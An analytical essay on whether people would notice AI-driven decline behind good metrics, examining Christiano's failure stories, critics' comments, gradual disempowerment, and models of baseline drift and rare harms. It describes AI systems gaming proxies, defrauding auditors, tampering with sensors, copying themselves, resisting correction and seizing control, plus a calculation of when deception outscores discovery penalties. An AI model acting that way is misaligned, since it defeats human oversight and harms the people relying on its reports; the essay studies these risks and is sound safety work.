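# Would people notice their lives getting worse behind good measurements? An objection to the "going out with a whimper" story of AI failure

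## The failure story and the objection to it

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people want. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the stereotyped picture of failure is a powerful, malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thought real failure would probably look different, and described two ways it could happen. The first, "going out with a whimper" (the whimper story for short), is slow. AI systems get better and better at whatever people can easily measure, people gradually lose the things they want but can't measure, and eventually nobody can steer society any more. In the second, "going out with a bang," systems that have learned to seek influence cause a sudden breakdown.

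Many readers' first reaction to the story is that people would surely notice, because they don't need a statistic to know that they are ill or have been robbed. The detection objection is the argument that people would notice real outcomes getting worse, whatever the measurements showed, and would correct the systems responsible. Real outcomes are the actual state of people's health, safety, wealth and relationships, regardless of how they are measured or reported.

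Both of Christiano's stories describe what would happen if researchers failed to build AI that tries to do what its operators intend. He wrote in the comments that he thought researchers would probably succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### How the whimper story runs

Christiano starts with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for actions that lead him to vote for her. Both methods work because success can be measured quickly. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder. The answer comes years later, if at all, and nobody can rerun the election many times, so whoever wants to help Bob has to understand why a piece of advice would be good for him.

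*What failure looks like* lists five pairs of goals with the same split. The first goal in each pair is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about.

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know |
| Reported life satisfaction | Living a good life |
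| Reported crimes | Crime |
| Wealth on paper | Effective control over resources |

The third row poses a difficulty for the detection objection because it puts a person's own report of how their life is going in the left-hand column, among the things a system could learn to push up.

Christiano uses "machine learning" to mean techniques that try many things and do more of what works, or that consider many things and do the one a model predicts will work. When such a process has a score to raise and gets more computing power, it searches more options and finds better ways to raise the score. Goals without a score get much less of this help. They still depend on human reasoning, which works about as well as it did before. So progress on measurable goals outpaces progress on the others, even if nobody decides to care less about truth or safety. Institutions already favor what they can measure,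 and Christiano expects them to do so more, because organizations that pursue measurable goals will do better and come to control more resources.

Tobias Baumann asked in the comments why AI would make this worse, since human organizations also optimize for what is easy to measure and a general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure too. Christiano agreed that AI doesn't have to have this bias, and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong with a particular way of building systems. If somebody learned to train systems on goals that are hard to measure, the forecast would no longer apply.

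Proxies serve well enough at first. Under heavy optimization they come apart from what they stood for, and Christiano gives four examples:

- Corporations deliver value to consumers as measured by profit. Eventually they make that profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- Investors own shares in ever more profitable corporations and try to use the money to affect the world. Advisers surround them and manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.
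- Law enforcement drives down complaints and raises people's reported sense of security, in the end by hiding its own failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.
- Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems. Eventually the laws achieve this by weakening people's ability to perceive the problems, with the help of convincing narratives about where the world is going.

The idea that people would notice is more plausible for some of these examples than for others. A victim of extortion knows about it. The investor never saw first-hand how his money was used on another continent and relied on reports from the start. Policing falls in between. A burgled household knows about its own burglary, but it needs some kind of record to know whether burglaries are rising across the city.

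### What people in the story notice

In the whimper story, people recognize the failures early on. They improve the proxies and add ad hoc restrictions against manipulation and abuse, and for a while this works. Then the arrangement becomes too complex for people to repair by reasoning about it, so they start making repairs by trial and error as well, which requires another easily measured objective. Later, large attempts at repair meet the combined resistance of millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

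Christiano doubts there will be a single moment when people agree that things have gone off the rails. Much of the population, he writes, already has a vague sense that something has gone wrong. They may push hard for reform, but their reforms generally won't be well directed. A state that really puts on the brakes falls behind economically and militarily. Intellectual elites disagree in good faith about whether the situation is bad at all. People "really will be getting richer for a while," and the forces taking control away from them don't look so different from ordinary corporate lobbying. Visible prosperity is weak reassurance, since appearing prosperous is one of the goals the systems optimize for.

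A vague sense of decline is weak evidence too. Christiano attributes it to the public of 2019, when almost everything in the whimper story was still in the future. If people often say things are getting worse when they aren't, a true report is hard to tell from a false alarm. Complaints are evidence of decline only to the extent that people complain more often when real outcomes are falling than when they aren't. If 60 percent of people would call the country worse off in either case, their complaints aren't evidence either way. A defender of the detection objection therefore needs more than widespread complaints.

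Accounts of the story differ on how much harm there would be to notice. In *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion*, a summary of the post and its comments, Ben Pace describes GDP, crime figures, life-satisfaction ratings and approval of Congress all improving while crime continues and people's lives are miserable. Pace added the misery himself, and he warned that he had probably made most of his errors where he tried to be more concrete than the original. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) reports that the economist Robin Hanson similarly took Christiano to fear that AI systems would collect such large agency rents (roughly, what an agent can keep for itself because the person it works for can't fully check on it) that people would end up "apocalypse level worse off." It also reports that Christiano, when asked about this, didn't think his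 scenario implied extremely high agency rents.

People are absolutely disempowered when they lose the means to live well, and relatively disempowered when they lose their share of influence over what happens while keeping or even increasing their wealth. The objection that people would notice is strongest against absolute disempowerment, because people could lose influence while still living in comfortable houses with good medical care.

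### The detection objection

The objection has appeared in print mostly as remarks within broader criticisms. One critic, writing on a forum at the end of the 2010s, offered a precedent from the early days of computing. George Dantzig had developed the simplex algorithm in 1947 to solve linear programs, which are problems of finding the best value of some quantity (say, the cheapest diet) subject to constraints (enough of every nutrient). Dantzig (1990) traced the work to his attempt to mechanize the Air Force's planning, for which he needed a model with an explicit objective. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) discusses his attempt to apply the method to his own diet.

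In the critic's telling, Dantzig carefully gathered his data and told his wife to feed him whatever the IBM 701 prescribed. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar (in another retelling, several liters a day). He removed vinegar from the list, and the next solution called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. The critic concluded that people try a new method on everything, quickly notice where it fails to solve their problem, and stop using it there, usually without large-scale harm. The critic also asked why, with so much machine learning already in use, there was no particular sign of the whimper story coming true, but didn't intend any of these objections to be decisive.

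The vinegar case is a weaker precedent than it looks, because Dantzig read the menu and saw the absurd error before anyone drank the vinegar. The case shows that people can catch a bad plan by inspecting it, but it is very little evidence that they would notice the plan's effects. A diet lacking a nutrient whose deficiency shows only after ten years would have passed the same inspection. Another reader added that people could take or leave the early algorithms' recommendations, whereas Christiano's systems act with some autonomy. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, also takes the whimper story to assume that AI runs a very large fraction of the economy, and nothing in 1950 resembled that.

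Donald Hobson, commenting under Christiano's post, imagined two everyday failures. In one, a traffic-light system sends drivers around in circles so that they don't count as part of a jam. In the other, a system for cutting crime makes the crime-report forms longer. Reported crime falls, but people quickly realize what is going on. In his account, each such failure causes an outcry, and mistrust slows the next deployment. Hobson expected the resulting systems to be no worse aligned than modern capitalism.

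He also conceded that after many rounds of patching, the crime system might come up with a method that people wouldn't notice. This concession deserves more weight than he gave it, because patching removes only the tricks that somebody noticed. The number of unnoticed tricks could grow even while people keep catching others, so the objection needs some reason to think that number stays small.

A third critic asked how automated police could keep surveys and studies from revealing the extent of their failures. On this view, the whimper story requires people to understand so little of an automated economy that they miss a disaster, and confusion about parts of it wouldn't be enough.

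None of these critics lays the argument out in steps. Reconstructed from their remarks, and put as strongly as possible, it has four premises:

1. People feel real outcomes directly. Illness hurts, hunger is hard to miss, and a lonely person doesn't need a survey to find out.
2. When those outcomes get worse, people recognize the change as a decline.
3. People can find the source of the decline.
4. People can act on what they have found while action still works.

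If all four premises hold, good numbers can't hide worsening lives for long. The objector also doesn't need everyone to notice. A few thousand patients with the same complaint, one stubborn journalist and a court might be enough. But the argument fails if any premise fails. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four together about 41 percent. The true figure could be higher because the premises aren't independent (people in pain look harder for causes). Even so, the conclusion isn't safe just because each premise is plausible.

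A defender of Christiano can reply to the first premise that much of what people take for experience is mediated. Direct experience is what a person learns from their own body, household and dealings without relying on a report, instrument or adviser. Mediated experience is what they believe about their own situation based on a test, record, news source or adviser. People experience a toothache directly, but usually not high blood pressure, the value of a pension or the safety of a street where they have never been attacked. The more of their situation people know through mediated experience, the more of it a system can misreport.

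One reply to the second premise is that if decline is slow enough, people's baseline, the earlier state against which they judge whether things are better or worse, moves down with it, so each year looks much like the last. Another difficulty, which Clarke credits to Shahar Avin, is that arguments are easier to make with clear measurements behind them. People who think something is wrong may have only a feeling that life isn't as good as it could be, while those who think the world is fine will have figures to point to.

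The trouble with the third premise is attribution, which means identifying what caused a change rather than just noticing it. Hobson's longer forms are an easy case because one agency made one change and the effect soon followed. Someone whose work, friendships and sleep all get somewhat worse over fifteen years has no single change to point to. Christiano's badly directed reformers notice many problems but go wrong in attributing them.

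Clarke considers the objection that people will eventually notice the problem and make a serious effort to fix it in time. He gives five reasons to doubt this. Firms and governments that hold back fall behind those that don't. People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions. Honest disagreement about whether there is a problem delays any common response. Society comes to depend on the systems and forgets the skills it would need to replace them. Finally, the systems themselves may resist correction. To illustrate dependence, he imagines research showing that using electricity would eventually make humanity's future less good than it could have been. He expects that people would modify the grid and try to undermine the study, but he doesn't expect anyone to switch the power off.

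Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that dependence and resistance mattered most to him. Christiano gave a similar reason in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that people can't roll the changes back once the automated system as a whole is much more powerful than they are and nearly everyone "doing anything in the world" opposes a reversal. Clarke calls his own evidence from historical precedents far from decisive, and he is unsure about the effect of speed. He thinks governments and companies would have been more likely to act together on climate change if its effects had shown up faster. But fast change also leaves less time for a repair. A quick decline would therefore make the objection's second premise more plausible and its fourth less plausible.

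## What the failure stories say would be felt

The detection objection applies only if there is a decline for people to notice, and readers of the whimper story disagree about whether there is one. Shah usually imagines a world where everyone alive leads a great life but has little control over the future. He thinks that world would be better than today's from moment to moment and could still have love, honor and justice. But he estimates that, in the long run, humanity would lose more than 99 percent of the value it could have achieved with the resources of the universe. When he mentioned this picture to about six people who were at least interested in AI safety, none of them shared it. They found the whimper story convincing as an account of a world worse than ours from moment to moment.

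Six people are little evidence about readers in general, but the objection is much stronger on the reading where daily life gets worse than on the one where everyone leads a great life. In the first case, people would have to keep believing the good numbers while millions who were ill, poor or frightened told each other about it. In the second, they would have no such experiences to share, because nobody can feel that humanity's share of control over the next thousand years has dropped from 90 percent to 10.

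Christiano's own comments mostly support Shah. He wrote that AI would probably still increase people's absolute wealth, and that this is a problem because people also care about their share of influence over the future. But the examples in *What failure looks like* include extortion, theft and police who coerce citizens, so readers who picture misery have some basis for it.

Clarke lists four ways the world might turn out if nobody could reverse the trend. The right-hand column below adds an inference about what people could learn from direct experience in each.

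| How the world turns out | What people could notice in their own lives |
|---|---|
| People become far less powerful than AI systems and slowly die out, as some insects have | Shortage and early death, perhaps spread over generations |
| Disease and ageing are gone, but people have no real freedom or understanding and live in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds | Good health, and possibly a feeling of emptiness |
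| Life is better than today, but human values are only one force among many and people can use 1 percent of the resources they might have had | Very little wrong |
| Life is much better than today, because people corrected the proxies along the way, though much of the potential still goes unused | Nothing wrong |

Clarke thinks Christiano had the third outcome in mind, but doesn't see why it should be the most likely and leaves the question open. The virtual worlds are an awkward case for the objection, because someone who can't stop playing may well say that she likes it and be reporting her experience accurately.

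People can disagree about this kind of loss even while it is happening. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting under Christiano's post, asked whether the post described a future catastrophe or just current events. He thought civilization had already lost most of its ability to get anything it couldn't measure within a short feedback loop. Most of the other commenters discussed the post as a forecast.

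### What the videos would show

Carl Shulman, who has long written about AI risk, complained in the discussion under *What failure looks like* that Christiano's wording misled people. A Vox article had described the whimper story as one in which humans become irrelevant but don't go extinct. Shulman expected misaligned systems to end up controlling military force, including robot armies, and to use it to take what people own, and he thought readers should be told this.

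Christiano answered that robot armies weren't a short-term worry in the whimper story. He thought people could probably build systems that really do avoid killing anyone, for instance by having the systems take actions they predict will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Checking whether the robots were killing people wouldn't reveal the deep problem, because seeing it would require understanding facts too complicated for humans to understand.

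Much of the objection is right. People can recognize a massacre on video, so a system that depends on their ratings avoids massacres. Their ability to detect harm protects them from the harms they can detect, but not from harms they would look at and approve.

Shulman then quoted Christiano's earlier writing back to him, which described a system that learns from people's scores for predicted observations. Such a system can score well by making the world good or by controlling what reaches the sensors, and the second is easier because a camera feed has fewer constraints on it than the world does. People could spot the tampering if they understood every action, but Christiano had thought understanding every action was hopeless once the plans got complicated, even with an AI of roughly human ability. The AI might work with an outside attacker who corrupts the sensor, or put a copy of itself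 on another server to help arrange the attack. Shulman asked whether Christiano was now very confident that no company would build something with this weakness.

Christiano replied that his story only required people to have access to some AI that behaves well. In his median failure case, people had solved enough of the problem to prevent the crudest tampering for a long time. He reasoned that most plausible ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI could recognize, so the tampering system would get a low score. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late. He also suggested that the disagreement arose because optimists find near misses the most realistic failures, while pessimists picture total ones.

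They disagreed more about how the failure would unfold than about how it would end. Christiano accepted that a robot takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps within a year or so, and that the comfortable period could look fairly brief to an onlooker. This weakens the reply to the detection objection that relies on people's baseline drifting, because a baseline may drift over decades, but people won't forget within a year what their lives used to be like. A short comfortable period doesn't help the objector either, because people would have only about a year to work out that something was wrong, and nothing in the videos would prompt them to start.

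### A story where everyone is healthier and happier

In 2021 Christiano published a second, much more detailed story. The people in it do nearly everything the objector would want. They watch carefully, catch deceptions and correct the systems responsible.

The story begins with a boom. Machine learning runs factories, warehouses and shipping, chooses investments and designs drones, and people still roughly understand what is going on. Then the work gets so complicated that they can't tell why one robot design is better than another, or whether an argument for an investment makes sense, so they judge by results. Companies pay their shareholders, customers like the products, bank balances rise, and American cities stay safe in elaborate war games.

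Judging by results produces some nasty surprises. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out when he tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy can make the messages from it look fine.

People fix these failures fairly easily. They stop training advisers on the account balance alone and add a large penalty for gains that later turn out to be fraudulent. If somebody corrects an audit, the corrected figures count. People use satellites to check the data from communication links, audit the auditors, and put a hundred more cameras around the one that somebody might corrupt. The systems learn that good early results count for little if something looks suspicious the next year.

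The fixes work. Drones that nobody can trace to an owner could steal, kidnap and extort, but people bring in rules that make attacks traceable before the problem gets out of hand. Hardly anyone understands how the rules operate, but everyone can see that the cities are pretty safe. People are better educated, and healthier and happier in every way they can measure. They believe the treaties between states work, because nobody is dying. One reader asked how they could know that nobody is dying, since people already depend on news sources for what happens elsewhere and could easily miss something horrible.

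For a while, automated watchdogs explain why some development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, nobody can tell the real warnings from the bogus ones. A system trained to find frightening stories can always find one, so people grow numb. Some automated auditors always report no problem, while more skeptical ones always report a problem they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components they can't understand. At this point people can learn nothing from a warning, because the watchdogs would produce the same one in a safe world.

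The ability to detect a catastrophe is the last thing to fail. Any catastrophe that would show up on camera would also show up in the forecasts, so the systems steer away from it. Eventually machines seize the sensors and data centers too quickly for anyone to see, and they permanently replace the incoming data with good news. They stop or kill anyone who would intervene. Christiano thought the machines would most likely either kill people incidentally while taking over the sensors or keep them alive, happy and powerless on a negligible share of resources.

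The objection's main prediction holds for almost the whole story. Lives get better until very near the end, so until then good numbers don't hide worsening lives. If an objector asked people midway through the story about their health, safety and wealth, their answers would be honest and encouraging.

### Why a penalty for discovery can fail

The weak point is the rule that punishes fraud when people discover it. Suppose a deceptive plan scores *g* points more than honest work if nobody ever finds out. People find out with probability *q*, and discovery costs the system *L* points. Deception has the higher expected score whenever

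*g* > *qL*.

If a system gains 10 points by deceiving and loses 1,000 if it is discovered, deception raises its expected score when the chance of discovery is below 1 percent. A penalty of 10,000 lowers that threshold to 0.1 percent, but no penalty is large enough if the chance of discovery is zero. The system can respond to either penalty by being honest or by making discovery less likely, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

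The records have the same blind spot. A fraud that nobody discovers goes into the training data as a success, so training encourages more of whatever produced it. Extra cameras and audits help by making fraud harder to hide, and for a long time honest work may be the easier way to score well. In the story, this lasts until machines build and defend the sensors. People can then improve their monitoring only by thinking of new things to check, and they think slowly compared with the automated systems around them.

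Some readers doubted that things would ever get so incomprehensible. One pointed out that somebody understands each layer of today's complicated technology, and that people would still have reports on each design's costs and benefits. Christiano replied that knowledge of outcomes was exactly the kind of understanding that scared him. People can learn little from outcome reports about a danger that builds up across a whole system, and suppressing near misses may turn them into catastrophes.

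Another reader asked why a security system couldn't earn a large reward by exposing the others. Christiano agreed that this would work if the system could show people the danger in terms they understood. His story therefore needs a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. He called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his default view, and he thought AI systems would more likely have enough time to help solve the problem first.

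He didn't present the story as his main forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. These percentiles can't be multiplied to get a probability for the story, because the three aren't independent (harder alignment makes a worse outcome more likely).

He also doubted that society would be so competent. In one family of stories he thought likely, everything becomes a mess much earlier, with AI systems committing widespread fraud and theft while the means of correcting them break down. The victims in those stories know what has happened to them, so the objector would be right that people notice, but noticing wouldn't save them.

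### Losing influence during a boom

Christiano's later story depends on systems that hide things. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any concealment or coordinated bid for power by AI. On their account, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also can't run without human labor and thought, so a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them content. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and labor has received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. Nobody has yet observed how a modern economy behaves when it no longer needs people.

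In their version of relative disempowerment, labor's share of GDP falls toward zero, but people still have money from investments, redistribution or a basic income. Rapid GDP growth and improving technology mask the shift in economic power. Almost all economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, even if nobody is worse off than people are now. Government could look better too, with less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. Protest would lose its force because the state would no longer need the protesters.

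Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach larger audiences. But those cultures remain marginal within modern states, even though someone who looked only at the art would see them flourishing.

In Kulveit and colleagues' version of absolute disempowerment, AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to afford necessities in an economy that still looked rich. An early sign could be rising prices for goods that take a lot of resources to produce. But wages might also rise at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow as AI automates more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. A worker who judged the transition by her own pay would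 think it was going well while she still had the most bargaining power. The model only illustrates a possible path, but it shows how people could be right about their current circumstances and still misjudge what comes next.

Kulveit and colleagues also raise the objection that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily," but nearly all their reasons concern coordination. People might use the state to protect their incomes, but companies that profit from AI would meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and the new policies would make them wealthier still. Redistribution could also backfire, since citizens who live on payments from the state have less leverage over it than citizens whose taxes it needs. All of this could happen in full view, so these reasons cast doubt on whether people could act in time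 much more than on whether they would notice.

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measurements for changes that people would have trouble noticing, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the share of popular content that people create. So people would need several statistics to notice relative disempowerment, although according to the objection they could do without them. Each statistic would be another proxy, and companies would have reasons to make it look good.

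### Noticing and reversing

People who lose power may notice even if they still live in comfort. In an online discussion of whether gradual disempowerment is plausible, a supporter of the idea gave the British monarchy as an example. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say over them. A critic replied that the kings had noticed they were losing power. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to both. The critic seems right. Powerful people watch their relative position closely, so those with the most influence to lose would probably notice relative disempowerment first. Ordinary voters, who have little individual influence, would have much less to notice.

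Clarke uses historical precedents to support his doubts that people could reverse the trend. Early farming arguably made life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, physical strain and a poorer diet, although researchers dispute some of the skeletal evidence. Farming communities grew larger than their foraging neighbors and displaced them. After some generations the farmers couldn't go back, because they had too many people to feed by foraging and had probably lost some of the skills. The decline was also so slow that no single generation had much basis for comparison.

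The colonization of New Zealand went faster. In 1769 only the Māori lived there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and each tribe had reason to keep trading because other tribes were buying guns, and those without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. Some 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. The British later broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war, and by 1872 they had substantial control over the country's future. The Māori noticed and fought back, but when they could most easily have refused the arrangement, their own experience had given them reason to accept it.

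Clarke also describes how AI could keep people from objecting without falsifying any figures. An automated police service with the goal of reducing complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't file any. Households that stayed quiet really would be safer, and their members could truthfully say so if asked, but the public would be less able to hold the police to account.

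### Asking AI advisers

People could use AI to help them notice all this. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Shah somewhat expected the whimper story's problem to be solved by default. The story seems to assume that human reasoning stays as powerful as it is now, but he thought people would naturally use capable AI to improve it. Shulman similarly argued that if people have fairly well aligned AI, they will immediately use it to build better aligned AI and to undo things like Facebook's click-maximizing manipulation. If they have lost the power to undo such things, they will go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore thought a long period between these two outcomes was unstable.

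A critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* made this more specific, proposing that people could ask AI systems what would happen under different forms of government or corporate control, and reject any that would leave them powerless. This wouldn't require anyone to act for the common good, because shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their own power and would want to know if they were about to lose it. Even if institutions deluded large numbers of people, the critic expected some to ask in time. The argument supports continued control by some people, possibly only a few, and the critic admitted that a typical person shouldn't find it reassuring.

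The proposal drew two main replies. The first was that organizations would have no time for advice, because an AI could simulate in seconds a meeting that would take people hours or weeks. The critic answered that people could let AI make the decisions and still ask it where those decisions were leading. The second reply was that good advice might be useless. A wise and law-abiding adviser could confirm that people were on course to lose control, explain that only a massive reform of government would help, and then decline to help them destabilize their existing government.

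Both sides were arguing about advisers that tell the truth. The critic said the argument depended on wise AI systems that are aligned with the individuals they advise. That is a fair assumption to make against *Gradual Disempowerment*, which claims that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its operators intended. But it comes close to assuming the conclusion when used against the whimper story, in which people haven't learned to build such systems. The people in Christiano's 2021 story have plenty of advisers, including incredibly powerful tutors who tell them about the world. He said that if the watchdogs had been aligned, they would have explained the risks to people as best they could.

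Partly aligned advisers might be enough if people could check their work. But a commenter who took up Shulman's argument noted that if people can check an AI's solutions to the alignment problem, supervising AI is already fairly easy. So the advisers would mostly help in situations where people had less need for them.

Christiano himself gave a better reason for optimism in an exchange about manipulation. A manipulator might generate many messages and send the one most likely to mislead its target, but an equally capable defender can also predict that the message will mislead and warn the target. On this view, recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one, so people need advisers roughly as good as the systems working against them. He allowed that this defense might fail where the right answer depends on things that other people know and the defender doesn't.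 The defender must also be aligned, since otherwise it might not give the warning.

Getting advisers like that may take time. The critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* imagined two AI companies, one that wants people to stay in control and one that doesn't care. One company starts with a random lead of up to three months, and the winner takes everything. If alignment is already solved, the careful company wins about half the time. If it isn't, the company might stop for a month to work on it, with an even chance of success. It then also needs a lead of more than a month, which it has in a third of cases, so its overall chance falls to one in six. The figures are invented, and the critic treated the delay as a one-time loss. But the careful company has to accept the delay before it has an adviser it can trust to say whether the delay was worthwhile.

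One participant in the same discussion also suggested that economic incentives could produce AI advisers that are superhuman at many tasks but poor at research on problems like this one, because such problems are hard to learn from training data. Trainers can check advice about next month's investments next month, but they would have to wait twenty years to check advice about whether a change in corporate law will leave people with less influence by then. They therefore have little evidence for correcting the long-term advice, and the people asking for it have little to judge it by except the adviser's confidence.

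## Models of when a decline can be felt

Whether people would notice a decline depends on how fast things get worse, how common the harm is, and how often people complain when nothing is wrong. Simple models show how much each of these matters. The numbers in the models of baselines, deaths and complaints are illustrative assumptions.

### A moving baseline

Suppose hospital care has quality *Q*, which falls at a rate *r* a year. A patient judges it against her baseline *B*, which drifts toward whatever she has recently been used to:

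d*Q*/d*t* = −*rQ*

d*B*/d*t* = (*Q* − *B*)/*T*

*T* sets how slowly the baseline moves. After a single sudden change, the baseline closes about 63 percent of the gap in *T* years. The decline the patient feels is the shortfall as a share of her baseline, (*B* − *Q*)/*B*.

If the baseline starts level with quality, the shortfall grows at first because the baseline lags behind. But a larger shortfall makes the baseline fall faster, until it falls at the same rate as quality. The baseline's rate of fall is (*B* − *Q*)/(*BT*), and setting this equal to *r* gives

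(*B* − *Q*)/*B* = *rT*.

If *rT* is less than 1, the felt shortfall rises toward *rT* and levels off there, however long the decline goes on. For example, if quality falls by 1 percent a year and *T* is 5 years, the limit is 5 percent.

| Years since the decline began | Quality lost | Felt shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 18.1% | 4.9% |
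| 30 | 25.9% | 5.0% |

A patient who notices only a shortfall of at least 10 percent will never notice this decline, or any decline of 2 percent a year or less. Above that rate, a slower decline can do more damage before she notices it. At 2.1 percent a year she notices after about 16 years, when 29 percent of the quality has gone, while at 3 percent she notices after about 6 years, when 16 percent has gone.

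The objection is much stronger when the harm is sudden. If quality drops by 20 percent overnight and stays there, the patient feels the whole drop at once, and her shortfall stays above 10 percent for about four years. Anyone who wants to use her anger to get the hospital repaired has about that long to do it.

The choice of five years for *T* is based on research about weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) found in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* that people judge the weather against recent years rather than longer history. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* gives the timescale as five years. That paper also reports that extreme temperatures kept making people unhappy after they stopped finding them remarkable. So the model is better read as describing when people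 think something is abnormal than when it hurts. The patient might be miserable in the worse hospital and still think it is normal.

The effect disappears if memory keeps the baseline where it started. The felt shortfall then equals the true loss, so a patient with the same 10 percent threshold notices a 1 percent annual decline after ten and a half years. A written record can also keep the baseline fixed for people who weren't there. *Decoding climate anomalies* gives the European heatwave of 2003 as an example. It probably wouldn't strike most decision-makers as extreme compared with the hot, dry years from 2018 to 2022, but it would against a 30-year reference period.

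The baseline can also move without anyone forgetting anything, because personal memories disappear when people retire or die. According to Geographical, the scientist David Pauly observed in 1995 that fishermen would say low yields had always been normal, despite evidence of a marked decline. They judged the stock largely by its state when their careers began. On the assumed numbers, a fisherman with thirty years' experience could remember a decline of 26 percent from his first catch, but his new apprentice would remember no decline.

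Written records help the objector only if they cover what got worse. An old table of waiting times can't show that doctors used to listen more carefully. Records are also mediated experience, which the objection wasn't supposed to need. Old records have an advantage over current figures because a system can't have optimized numbers that people wrote down before it existed. But it could still change how people count the new numbers, and then comparing them with the old ones would mean little.

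Even with a fixed baseline, a slow change can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) simulated four walking robots and trained a model to predict each robot's next sensor readings. Hong then added a steadily growing error to the readings and compared the model's prediction errors with those from before the drift. As the drift rate increased, the drift went from almost never being detected to almost always being detected within a narrow range of rates. Each run ended 700 steps after the drift began, so some of the slower drifts might have become detectable later.

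One of the robots, a one-legged hopper, often fell before any detector could respond. At one moderate rate of drift, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The hopper was fragile to begin with, and even with almost no drift it fell in about half of the runs. A society differs from a robot in many ways, but its people also have to notice a decline before they lose the ability to correct it.

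*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models that second deadline with differential equations and assumed numbers. In the model, the ability of human institutions to contest and change AI recommendations passes a point of no return after about 15 to 20 years. A patient with a fixed memory would take ten and a half years to notice a decline of 1 percent a year, so she would still have some time left. If she had a moving baseline and the decline were 2.1 percent a year, she would take 16 years to notice, which might be too late. This comparison shows only that people who eventually notice a decline may not notice in time, and it can't give a forecast because the two models describe different quantities.

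### Harms that are too rare to see

A good memory doesn't help much if a person sees too few cases. Suppose the yearly risk of death rises from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. In a country of 10 million people, that means 10,000 extra deaths a year, but someone who judges only from the people she knows could take a long time to notice.

Watching one person for one year gives one person-year of evidence. If deaths are independent, and she watches *n* person-years at the old rate *p*₁ and another *n* at the new rate *p*₂, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about √((*p*₁ + *p*₂)/*n*). The difference reaches two standard errors, a common minimum for taking it seriously, when

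*n* = 4(*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here that comes to 4 × 0.021/0.001², or 84,000 person-years in each period. Someone with 150 acquaintances would need 560 years at the old rate and another 560 at the new one. Even then, she would have only about a 50% chance of seeing a difference that large, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. In one decade, she would expect 15 deaths among her acquaintances at the old rate and 16.5 at the new one, while chance alone typically moves the total by about four.

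| Change in the yearly risk | Person-years needed in each period | Years needed with 150 acquaintances |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 120 | 0.8 |
| 1% to 2% | 1,200 | 8 |
| 1.0% to 1.1% | 84,000 | 560 |
| 0.005% to 0.01% | 240,000 | 1,600 |

The objection holds up well in the top row. If a serious illness went from striking one person in ten each year to one in five, people would notice within a year without statistics. The bottom row is closer to what people usually mean by safety. If a harm that strikes 5 people in 100,000 doubled, nobody could tell from the people they know, so people know how safe they are mostly through statistics.

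Sometimes one death is enough for people to notice a problem. If the extra deaths, 0.1 percent of people each year, all had a bizarre cause nobody had seen before, someone with 150 acquaintances would expect to hear of one about every seven years, and a single case might start an investigation. People often discover dangers by recognizing an odd case rather than by estimating a rate. But if the extra deaths looked like ordinary heart attacks, no single case would stand out.

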